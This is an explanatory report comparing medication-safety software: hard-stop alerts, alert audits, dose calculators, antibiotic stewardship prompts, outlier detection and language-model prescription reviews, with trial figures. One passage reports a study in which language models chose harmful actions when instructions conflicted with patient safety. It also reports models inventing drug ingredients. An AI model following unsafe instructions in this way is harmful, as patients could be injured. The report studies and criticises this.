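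The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia, with 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners. For half of them, the software blocked the second drug. A clinician ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and one whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could get past the block without a call only by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia, which they did seven times. The other half continued with the phone calls.

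The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 hard stops (57%), compared with 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) on which a control clinician would have seen one. Strom and Schinnar write that the hard-stop group was 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of hard stops, about half the control group's rate of 86.5%.

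The ten-minute limit puts the control group at a disadvantage, because a pharmacist's call might well come later. The measure also does not show how many patients took both drugs. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The trial was meant to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it after six because four of the 52 patients in the hard-stop group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. At the start, the board had been so sure the hard stop would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

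Nobody knows whether the hard stop prevented more harm than it risked, because the researchers did not count bleeds among patients who received both drugs. The trial does support Leapfrog's advice to reserve hard stops for orders that are never justified, because some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, and a block will sometimes delay the right treatment.

A hard stop can also delay treatment if it cancels an order without offering an alternative. If it only cancelled Mrs Hall's order, a busy doctor might leave her clot untreated until the evening. Offering 80 mg once a day on the same screen would avoid that.

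### Finding faulty warnings

Staff override some warnings because the rule no longer fits the way they work. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues looked for such warnings at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They ranked about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023 by how often staff overrode them, and plotted each one over time. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then discussed the worst ones in a single meeting. When the panel could not explain an alert, the researchers interviewed the people who had built it and those who saw it.

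Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The alert with the most overrides, 13% of the total, reminded doctors to check the medicines a patient had been taking at home. Staff overrode it 99% of the time. The reminder concerns a real danger, since omitted home medicines were the most common error in EQUIP, but it appeared too early, whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

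Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, began firing much more often in April 2023, when the hospitals ended universal masking, though nobody had changed its code. It was meant for infection control staff but was interrupting bedside nurses, who thought the job was not theirs. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it silently, and only to infection control staff.

The method is quick and uses tools already in the record system, but the researchers left out interaction and allergy warnings, so nobody has shown that it works for the warnings doctors override most. They also did not report whether overrides fell after the repairs. Ranking rules by overrides puts noisy rules at the top of the list, so it can miss rules that have stopped working.

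### Checking what a silenced warning would have caught

A hospital that switches off a useful warning is unlikely to notice the harm. Suppose a warning appears 2,000 times a year, doctors accept 2% of them, and one in 20 of the orders they change would have injured a patient. Switching it off adds two injuries a year, too few to stand out in the hospital's total. Studies of warnings rarely measure injuries either. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings, of which 18 covered ways to reduce alert fatigue and only five assessed clinical outcomes.

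The most useful check a hospital can make before changing a warning is to read the records of patients whose doctors accepted it, because those decisions might have been different without the warning. In the example, that means 40 records. The hospital should also sample some overrides, because doctors who left the order unchanged on the screen may still have followed the advice.

After the change, the rule can keep running silently and log each order it would have flagged. Reviewers can then apply triggers like those in the intensive care study to the logged patients. At the rates in that study, they would find about 65 injuries in 100 records picked out by a trigger, compared with about two in 100 records of exposed patients chosen at random. If injuries appear, the hospital can switch the warning back on.

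The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends that hospitals give staff a way to report unnecessary warnings and periodically review mild, moderate and severe drug-interaction warnings. Staff reports won't reveal missing warnings, though, because doctors can't report a warning they never saw. Repeating the Leapfrog test would show whether the system still warns about the orders it should.

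## Software that proposes a drug or a dose

Software that recommends a drug or dose acts before the doctor has settled on an order, so it can supply knowledge the doctor lacks, whereas a warning only reveals the gap. For example, a doctor who has never adjusted enoxaparin for failing kidneys may learn from a warning that twice a day is too much, but still have to look up the right dose.

A recommending tool needs the reason for treatment because the right dose often depends on it. Doctors also use enoxaparin to prevent clots, usually at 40 mg once a day. A check that has only the drug and the dose can't show whether 40 mg is a normal preventive dose or half of what Mrs Hall needs. The reason also narrows the choice of drug. If the Brazilian doctor who picked nitroprusside instead of nitroglycerin had first entered "angina", a recommending tool would not have offered nitroprusside. However,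 doctors must make an extra entry for every order, and they may not yet know what is wrong with a patient who has just arrived.

### From a reason for treatment to a list of orders

For Mrs Hall, a tool that starts from the reason for treatment could work like this:

1. The doctor enters "clot in a leg vein".
2. The software looks up the drugs that the hospital's guideline allows for that condition.
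3. It fetches her age, weight, clearance, allergies and current drugs, and removes any drug that is unsafe for her.
4. It calculates a dose and frequency for each drug that is left.
5. It sorts the orders by the guideline's preference, and the doctor picks one.

The result might be the following list, invented for this example.

| Proposed order | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| 1. Enoxaparin 80 mg once a day | First choice in the guideline, with the frequency reduced because her clearance is 22 |
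| 2. Heparin by continuous infusion | Depends less on the kidneys, but needs repeated blood tests |
| Not offered: dabigatran tablets | Unsuitable when clearance is below 30 |

Each step depends on the one before it, so if the doctor enters the wrong condition, the software will propose a list of correctly calculated doses for a disease the patient does not have. Some newer tools use a language model for part of this work, and the next section covers them.

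### A test with 24 prescribers in London

*Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised test of Touchdose at a London hospital trust between December 2022 and April 2023. The prescriber enters a drug and a reason for treatment, and Touchdose calculates a dose for the patient, mainly from the *British National Formulary*.

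Twenty doctors and four prescribing pharmacists each worked through ten invented cases on paper, five with the tool and five with the hospital's usual resources, in randomised order. The cases required steps such as calculating body surface area or applying a maximum dose. In both arms, participants typed the final prescription into the hospital's prescribing system. Four pharmacists who did not know which arm each prescription came from then decided whether it contained an error, such as a dose more than 10% outside the recommended range.

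| | Usual resources | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 120 | 120 |
| Orders with an error | 34 (28.3%) | 8 (6.6%) |
| Wrong dose | 31 | 8 |
| Dose more than 25% outside the range | 22 | 6 |
| Wrong formulation | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong route | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong frequency | 3 | 0 |
| Median time per order | 198 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 57.2 | 41.5 |

The odds of an error were 82% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.18, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.41). An earlier American simulation with a different prototype had similar results.

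Participants using their usual resources made mistakes in finding the dose, applying the maximum or doing the calculation, and the tool does all three steps. Only one of the eight wrong doses in the tool's arm arose in the tool itself. The tool made up for gaps in participants' knowledge of the drug, but it calculated five of the wrong doses from patient details that participants had misread in the paper case.

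Participants made 12 errors in the first half of their sessions and 30 in the second, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for use of the tool. The adjustment would have made little difference if equal numbers had started with and without the tool, so most participants probably used the tool first, or the table contains a mistake. If most did use it first, tiredness may have added errors to the usual-resources arm, although the adjusted odds ratio was still 0.16.

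### What prepared cases cannot show

The researchers chose less common drugs so that participants could not rely on memory. The 28.3% error rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on hospital wards, where pharmacists in the EQUIP study found errors in about 9% of orders. Many of those errors were failures to prescribe medicines that patients already took at home. Software that calculates doses has fewer errors to correct when most orders are for familiar drugs.

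Each case also gave the patient's weight and diagnosis. On a ward, the software would take the weight from the record, and one participant complained that recorded weights are "often massively wrong". Nobody paged the participants or told them what the consultant wanted. The test involved no real patients and no ward pharmacist to catch mistakes, so it can't show how many of the prevented errors would have harmed someone.

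The standard for a correct order came partly from the drug reference that the tool uses, which gives the tool an advantage wherever experts would accept another dose. The paper's affiliations include Dosium, the company behind Touchdose.

The test result also applies only to choosing a dose, because participants started from the drug named in the case and none of them used Touchdose's function for searching by condition. The version they tested might not have helped Mrs Hall either, because participants asked the developers to add adjustments for kidney function.

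### INSPIRE: prompts on the choice of antibiotic

The INSPIRE trials tested recommendations about which drug to prescribe on real patients. When someone arrives in hospital with an infection, doctors usually have to start an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the germ. Extended-spectrum antibiotics also kill resistant or unusual bacteria, so doctors often choose them to be safe. But these drugs encourage resistance and raise the risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection.

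All the hospitals belonged to HCA Healthcare, the largest private group of community hospitals in the United States. The trials randomised whole hospitals to usual practice or to a package of prompts, education and reports on clinicians' own prescribing. When a clinician outside intensive care ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic in the first three days, the system required them to enter a reason. The software then estimated the patient's risk of infection with the germs that the drug is meant to cover. If the risk was below 10%, it recommended a standard antibiotic, which the clinician could order with one click.

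The prompt appears after the clinician has made a choice, as a warning does, but it also offers a replacement based on the reason for treatment and the patient's data. The estimates came from decision trees, which sort patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. For pneumonia, the researchers built the trees from the records of 199,903 earlier patients, using more than 50 facts such as previous infections, recent antibiotics and how common resistant germs were at that hospital.

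*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* and *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (both Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) report the first two trials, which ran together. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) report two more. The main measure was days of extended-spectrum treatment in the first three days, with each drug counted separately.

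| Infection | Hospitals | Patients | Fall in extended-spectrum days, compared with usual practice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | 96,451 | 28% (22% to 34%) |
| Urinary tract | 59 | 127,403 | 17% (11% to 23%) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 118,562 | 28% (21% to 33%) |
| Abdominal | 92 | 198,480 | 35% (29% to 40%) |

Patients in the prompt hospitals also had 11% to 23% fewer days of extended-spectrum antibiotics after the third day of their stay, according to ContagionLive (2025).

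Yet clinicians rejected most of the prompts. In the pneumonia trial, Gohil and colleagues found that clinicians switched only 591 of the 4,718 patients for whom a prompt appeared (12.5%). The figure in the abdominal trial was 12.2%. By override rate, the prompts look no better than the alerts doctors usually ignore.

Most of the change came before the prompt could appear. In the pneumonia trial, clinicians made an extended-spectrum drug their first choice for 26.1% of patients in the prompt hospitals and 35.5% in the others, a difference of about nine patients in 100. Switches made at the prompt account for fewer than three more patients in 100. Clinicians may have learned from earlier prompts that resistant germs were rare, or the education and the reports on their prescribing may have persuaded them. The researchers think the prompts caused most of the change, because use fell within three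 months and education usually takes longer. But clinicians got the prompts, education and reports together, so the speed of the change isn't enough to show how much the prompts contributed.

In both groups, clinicians entered pneumonia as the reason for about 80% of the patients who left hospital with that diagnosis, so they do not seem to have avoided the prompt by entering a different reason.

The software classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low risk, so it recommended the standard drug for nearly everyone. Fewer than 2% of those low-risk patients turned out to have a resistant germ. A simple rule of starting with the standard antibiotic unless the patient has had a resistant infection might have worked about as well, though doctors may find it easier to trust a figure calculated for the individual patient.

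### Whether the narrower antibiotics were safe

In the pneumonia trial, 6.7% of patients in hospitals with the prompt later moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% in the other hospitals. The average stay was 7.1 days with the prompt and 6.8 days without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who started on a standard antibiotic were no more likely to need a stronger one later in hospitals with the prompt (10.8%) than in the others (11.9%).

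The main analysis left out patients who went to intensive care in the first two days. This group might include patients whose first antibiotic had failed badly. When the researchers included patients who moved to intensive care after the first day, the results barely changed.

The abdominal trial is less reassuring. Gohil and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rise of no more than 10% in the rate of transfers to intensive care. They estimated a 10% rise, with a 90% confidence interval from a 1% fall to a 23% rise, so the trial could not rule out an increase above that limit. In the abstract, they call this result "indeterminate" but still conclude that the prompts did not increase transfers.

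Doctors are especially reluctant to use narrower drugs in people with cancer, whose immune systems may be weak. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 36,861 patients with cancer in the four trials. Days of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 17% to 27%, and deaths in hospital were similar in both groups. Only 2% to 6% of patients had a severe shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, too few to show whether the prompts were safe for people with that condition.

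The trials show that hospitals can substantially cut their use of extended-spectrum antibiotics without an obvious rise in harm. Patients should get fewer resistant infections and *C. difficile* infections as a result, but neither was a main outcome. Only 59 of the 138 eligible hospitals joined the first two trials, and all 59 were community hospitals, so the results may not apply where resistant germs are more common.

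### Broad advice on older patients' medicines

Two European trials used software for a much wider task, reviewing all the drugs an older inpatient was taking. Both used the STOPP and START criteria, which list drugs that older people should usually stop and useful drugs that doctors often fail to start.

In the SENATOR trial (O'Mahony et al., 2020), researchers randomised 1,537 older patients in six hospitals. Half received usual care, and for the other half, software produced a report with advice for their doctors. Within 14 days, 24.5% of patients in the software group and 24.8% in the usual-care group had a probable or certain adverse drug reaction. Doctors followed only about 15% of the advice.

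That low uptake may be enough to explain the result. Even if following all of the advice would have prevented every one of these reactions, following 15% of it would have prevented only about 15% of them, cutting the rate from 24.8% to about 21%. A trial of this size could easily miss that difference, and full compliance must in reality prevent far fewer reactions than this assumes.

In OPERAM, which Blum and colleagues published in 2021, a doctor and a pharmacist used the software to review the medicines of patients aged 70 or over with several long-term conditions, and discussed its suggestions with the patient and the ward doctors. The trial included 2,008 patients in four university hospitals. Uptake was much better. Of the patients with at least one unsuitable prescription, 62% had at least one recommendation in effect two months later, most often to stop a drug.

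Over the next year, 21.9% of OPERAM's intervention group were readmitted to hospital for a drug-related problem, compared with 22.4% of patients who had usual care (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.17). The trial could have missed a useful reduction, but there was no sign that stopping the drugs did harm. Better uptake did not bring a clear benefit, so low compliance can't fully explain SENATOR's result.

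### Dose calculators

A dose calculator works out the dose of a single drug, usually to reach a target value. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions to reduce medication errors* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) includes two randomised trials of insulin calculators and one of a calculator for mycophenolate, a drug that stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ.

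Critically ill patients often get insulin through a drip, and nurses adjust the rate after each blood sugar reading. In a trial in an Atlanta intensive care unit, nurses set the rate using either a computer program or a paper chart. Average blood sugar was 103 milligrams per decilitre with the program and 117 with the chart, and the program did not cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. It did not reduce deaths or shorten stays. In Virginia, a calculator for cardiac patients kept more readings within the target range than a paper protocol did.

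The mycophenolate trial followed kidney transplant patients at several French hospitals for a year. Doctors in one group adjusted the dose with software that estimated each patient's exposure to the drug from a few blood samples. Doctors in the other group used a fixed dose, which they could change on clinical grounds but without seeing drug levels. The software group had fewer treatment failures and rejections, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from the blood tests it relied on. In a larger trial of the same idea, with about 900 patients, dosing to a target exposure did no better than a fixed dose. The investigators thought doctors had been reluctant to change doses as much as the target required.

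Warfarin dosing is harder to improve, because warfarin clinics already have practice adjusting the dose to a blood test. Poller and colleagues (2008) randomised more than 13,000 patients to doses chosen by a computer program or by experienced staff. The program kept blood test results in range slightly more of the time, but the overall number of bleeds and clots did not clearly differ.

### Why narrow tasks do better

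A nurse finds out from a patient's blood glucose within an hour or two whether an insulin dose was right, and the software uses that reading to adjust the next dose, so a mistaken recommendation does not last long. It takes longer to find out whether a 78-year-old was right to stop a sleeping tablet.

Narrow advice also reaches clinicians when they can act on it. The INSPIRE prompt concerned a drug the clinician was ordering at that moment. A medication review, by contrast, may recommend stopping a drug that a family doctor started years ago for reasons the hospital doctor doesn't know. The patient has to agree, and the family doctor may restart the drug after discharge.

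The results differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. INSPIRE counted days of antibiotics and the insulin trials measured blood sugar, both of which the software influences directly. OPERAM counted admissions over a year, many of which are unrelated to the drugs on the STOPP and START lists. If researchers had judged OPERAM by the number of unsuitable drugs stopped, it would have looked successful.

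A tool can also hit its target without helping patients if the target is wrong. In NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,000 intensive care patients published in 2009, more patients died when staff aimed for tight control of blood sugar than when they aimed for a looser target. A calculator that achieved tight control more reliably would not have made those patients safer.

Dosing Mrs Hall's enoxaparin has most of the features of a narrow task. It involves one drug and a simple calculation, and the doctor ordering the dose can correct it. But staff do not routinely measure enoxaparin levels in the blood, so if the software used an old weight or a wrong clearance, the first sign of the mistake might be a bleed.

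## Checkers built on machine learning and language models

A fixed rule can catch only the errors that somebody has described in advance. Some newer checkers use past orders to learn which drugs and doses usually go with which patients, and flag orders that do not fit. Others use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read the patient's record and list problems with the drugs in it.

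### Learning which orders are usual

Outlier detection flags cases that differ from most others. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes how the software uses past records to estimate how likely an event is in a given context, such as a particular dose for a patient of a particular age. It then flags a new event if that probability is very small.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 orders for enoxaparin at treatment doses. The figures here are invented.

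| Past orders used for comparison | Once a day | Twice a day | Share twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Patients weighing 70 to 90 kg | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Patients with a clearance below 30 | 196 | 4 | 2% |

Mrs Hall's order looks normal compared with orders for all patients or for patients of her weight. It stands out only if the software compares it with orders for other patients whose kidneys are failing. The model doesn't need a handwritten rule about enoxaparin, but someone still has to choose which facts about the patient it uses. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticises one method for using only the dose and the number of doses a day. Such a method could catch an order for a gram of lorazepam, but it would miss Mrs Hall's overdose because it ignores kidney function.

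The hospital must also decide how unusual an order has to be before the software flags it. With a cut-off of 1%, the software would pass Mrs Hall's order, because four comparable patients, or 2%, got the same one. Those four orders may all have been errors. If doctors at this hospital forgot to adjust for poor kidney function half the time, the software would treat the overdose as no more unusual than the right dose.

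### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An unusual order can be correct. A doctor may prescribe a very high dose for a rare disease, or may have chosen Mrs Hall's higher dose on purpose. When a guideline changes, the new, correct dose looks unusual until enough doctors have adopted it, while the outdated dose still looks normal.

Which prescriptions the software flags as unusual also depends on how doctors prescribe in the country where it was trained. Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, compared models from Taiwan and the United States. The models disagreed most about opioids, because doctors in the two countries prescribe them differently.

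An outlier alert is also harder to judge than a rule-based warning, because it can show the doctor that few similar patients got this dose but not why the dose would be dangerous.

### Outlier alerts in hospitals

*Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (Segal et al., 2019) describes the use of MedAware, an outlier-detection system, on one medical ward of a large Israeli hospital for 16 months, alongside the hospital's existing warnings. MedAware flagged 0.4% of orders. Ward staff judged 85% of its alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and 43% of the alerts led to a change in later orders.

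Sixty percent of the alerts came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. Many rule-based checks run only when the doctor signs the order, so they would miss the problem if Mrs Hall arrived with healthy kidneys that failed on her fourth day in hospital. A system that keeps comparing active orders with new test results could catch it.

*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* gives the underlying counts, with 282 alerts for 78,017 prescriptions and 135 prescriptions stopped or changed. That is 48% of alerts, so the two publications probably counted changes differently. The ward saw about four alerts a week, whereas the Rotterdam wards saw 34 for every 100 orders.

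The study doesn't show how many errors the system missed, because nobody checked the orders it didn't flag. If the ward's doctors made errors as often as those in EQUIP, about 6,900 of the 78,017 orders contained an error, including about 500 with a serious one. Staff found about 226 alerts useful. Even if each of those had pointed to a different serious error, the system would have caught fewer than half of the serious errors. The comparison is rough because EQUIP also counted omitted drugs.

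*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the use of MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rule-based system, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the old system still led to about 12 times as many changes in total as MedAware, because it generated 100 times as many alerts. MedAware would then be a useful addition to the rules but a poor replacement for them.

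In a later evaluation, the same system produced 10,668 alerts on records from two academic medical centres in Boston. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors*, reviewers who read patients' charts found 79.7% of the alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of them. This supports using the system alongside the existing software. In an earlier, less favourable chart review, three quarters of the alerts were valid and three quarters of those were useful, or about 56% of all alerts.

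Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for medication error detection*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2025. Studies of outlier methods often found that more than 75% of alerts were correct, but nobody had systematically measured the share of errors the methods caught. More than half of the 22 were single-centre studies, and few teams had tested a model at another hospital or on new patients.

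### Learning from pharmacists' corrections

Most newer models learn from examples labelled as right or wrong, and these labels are hard to get. A hospital can use the orders that its pharmacists corrected, but the errors they missed then count as good orders. Hêche and colleagues describe a model that learned from orders doctors had cancelled, although only about 70% of those contained a real error.

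Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, combined a model trained on labelled examples with fixed rules for drugs that slow clotting, including enoxaparin. Forty-four rules cover patient factors such as weight and kidney function, and 1,129 cover drug interactions. The researchers built the model from 75,200 orders at a Korean hospital in 2020, 812 of which pharmacists had corrected for errors. It estimates the chance that a pharmacist would need to step in. Pharmacists see flagged orders on a screen they use while reviewing orders, so doctors get no extra alerts.

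To test the system, at least two pharmacists reviewed every order for these drugs on a few days in 2024 at the original hospital (A) and two others.

| Hospital | Orders | Flagged | Flagged orders that needed a pharmacist to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 (19%) | 12 |
| B | 966 | 310 (32%) | 82 |
| C, September | 417 | 117 (28%) | 22 |
| C, December | 31 | 7 (23%) | 4 |

The system flagged all 120 orders that needed action, but with a sample this small, it could still miss as many as 3% of such orders. About 23% of the flagged orders needed action, far more than the 5% in the earlier invented example of fixed rules. However, this system checks only one group of drugs and flags more than a quarter of the orders for them.

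Jeong and colleagues gave the highest possible risk score to any order that broke a rule, and used a machine-learning model to score the rest. The model can therefore add alerts but can't suppress false alarms from the rules. In pilot testing, the system sometimes retrieved outdated blood results.

*Pharmacist-led surgical medicines prescription optimization and prediction service improves patient outcomes* reports that doctors at one hospital accepted 43.9% of pharmacists' recommendations before the hospital introduced a machine-learning model and 71.3% afterward. The model may have made pharmacists more persuasive by choosing better cases for them, but the hospital also expanded the pharmacists' role, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

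### How a language model reviews an order

A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. A review of Mrs Hall's drugs could work like this:

1. The software turns her record into text, including her age, weight, diagnoses, blood results and current orders.
2. It searches the hospital's guidelines for passages about those drugs and adds them. This step, called retrieval, is optional.
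3. It adds an instruction to review the orders as a clinical pharmacist would.
4. The model writes a list of problems, with a reason and a suggested change for each.

The instruction can be detailed. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave their models definitions of 14 types of error and a fixed format for the answer. For Mrs Hall, a good answer would identify the error as an inappropriate dosing regimen, cite her clearance of 22 and suggest 80 mg once a day.

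If the record includes the doctor's notes, the model can use information that rules can't process. The notes might give the reason for treatment, which an indication-based tool requires the doctor to enter. They might also explain that the doctor chose the higher dose on purpose, so the model would not flag the order.

| | Fixed rule | Outlier detection | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its knowledge | Experts who write rules | Past orders | Training text, and any guidelines supplied |
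| Typical false alarm | A combination that is safe for this patient | A rare order that is right | A sound order, with a plausible but wrong reason |
| Typical miss | An error nobody wrote a rule for | An error doctors often make | A drug or test that should be in the record but is not |
| Same answer every time | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains it | Often not |

### Invented facts, omissions and changing answers

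Language models can invent a drug's ingredients, which rule-based software does not do, although its ingredient lists may be out of date. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that gave false information about Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three patients' reviews. The model's output described it as containing the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel in one review, as a calcium channel blocker in another, and as an opioid in the third. Each error led to a warning about a danger that did not exist. Software can prevent this kind of mistake by looking up the ingredients in a drug database instead of relying on the model.

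Omissions are harder to catch, because the model has to identify what is missing. The NHS system several times failed to flag that a patient taking methotrexate had not been prescribed folic acid, which protects against its side effects. It could also recommend too much treatment. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure and frailty had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the system recommended restarting all four. A clinician thought this inappropriate at her stage of life.

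A chatbot's answers can also change for the same patient, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. When Normand and colleagues ran each patient through the system ten times, only 14% of patients got highly consistent results. Mrs Hall's overdose might therefore trigger a warning on Monday and none on Tuesday, so one passed test does not guarantee that the model will catch the same error again. A rule that misses her overdose will miss it in every similar patient, so a tester can find the gap with one order and repair it.

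The wording of a request also affects how safely language models respond. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research led by Mount Sinai in New York and published in *Communications Medicine*. The researchers gave 20 models 601 invented or record-based cases in which an instruction conflicted with the patient's safety. The models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time, and 10.1% of the time when the researchers added a brief reminder to verify or escalate. In 80.4% of the sets of ten identical runs, the model gave the same type of answer every time. The cases were multiple-choice, so the percentages can't predict how often a hospital system would do harm. But a tool that follows unsafe instructions would be little help to a junior doctor entering a consultant's order.

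### Tests on prepared cases

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from autumn 2023 in which four models wrote drug plans for seven invented intensive care patients. Seven critical care pharmacists rated each plan. They identified a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their ratings of GPT-4's plans and 57.1% of their ratings of Claude 2's. One model recommended 250 ml of very concentrated salt solution for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when the usual dose is 30 ml. These models are now several generations old, and writing a whole plan is harder than checking an order, so the study is mainly useful as a record of early performance.

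In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They put 91 errors into 40 invented cases from 16 specialties in Singapore. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. In an earlier round, the model alone had found 51%, but only about a third of the problems it listed were real.

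The gain from 46% to 61% could be due to chance (p = 0.38), as one would expect with six pharmacists. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists and the model together found 66%, about one and a half times the share pharmacists found alone. But pharmacists found 52% of dosing errors without help and only 43% with the model. Mrs Hall's overdose is a dosing error, so on these figures the model would have made the pharmacist slightly less likely to catch it.

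Retrieving guidelines for the models helped the weaker ones but not the best one, which found 49% of errors with the guidelines and 51% without. Ong and colleagues suggest that a model may give muddled advice when a retrieved passage conflicts with what it learned in training.

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with 27 pharmacists from three large hospitals, who sat a two-hour, closed-book exam with 100 questions. The strongest models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. Models had improved quickly. In a 2024 comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored 5.23 on prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90. The exam still favoured the models because its questions came from pharmacists' textbooks, which may have been in the models' training data, and because the pharmacists could not look things up as they can at work.

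In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. Experts had identified 270 problems in the prescriptions. Kimi found 70% of the problems, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen 57%, Doubao 52% and ChatGPT 45%. The ChatGPT version was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's better models would do.

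| Type of problem | Number | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose or usage | 94 | 45% | 79% |
| Contraindication | 44 | 52% | 82% |
| Drug does not fit the diagnosis | 41 | 17% | 59% |
| Interaction | 33 | 30% | 73% |
| Wrong fluid for dissolving the drug | 26 | 27% | 58% |
| Wrong form or route | 18 | 67% | 89% |
| Duplicate | 12 | 50% | 75% |
| Missing allergy test | 2 | 0% | 50% |

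Even the best chatbot missed a quarter of the duplicates and more than a quarter of the interactions. Fixed rules with a good database can easily catch both, so a hospital that used a language model would want to keep its rules. Huang and colleagues scored only the problems that the experts had listed, so the results don't show how many false alarms a pharmacist would have to read. No pharmacists took the same test.

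In March 2026, Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026, in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*) tested ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1, the newest models in any of these tests. They asked the models when patients having an injection near the spine or nerves should stop and restart drugs that slow clotting. The answer depends on the drug, the dose and often the patient's kidney function, much as it does for Mrs Hall.

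| Answer, compared with the 2025 US guideline | ChatGPT 5.3 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 64% | 62% |
| Waiting time too short, so a risk of bleeding | 20% | 12% |
| Waiting time too long, so a risk of clots | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

Three researchers entered the same 25 cases from different locations, and Gemini's answers differed significantly between researchers. The models were not given the guideline and had only what they found themselves, but a hospital tool could supply it. Models have also improved since the spring, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can now do.

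Doctors are adopting AI tools without waiting for hospitals to choose them. Willson and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally. The company behind OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, claims almost two thirds of American physicians as active users. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) summarises a paper by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. They found that OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about miscarriage with research that did not apply. These examples show that such errors happen, but they don't measure how often.

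Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors, also published a comparison in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's new dose checker did better than general-purpose models. Doximity was promoting its own product, so researchers with no financial interest in it need to repeat the comparison.

### Reviews of real NHS records

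Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and anyone can download, on the records of 277 real primary care patients. They chose patients with a wide range of risks from the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model was given only coded entries such as diagnoses, results and prescriptions, with no doctors' notes or drug reference. An experienced clinician judged its answers.

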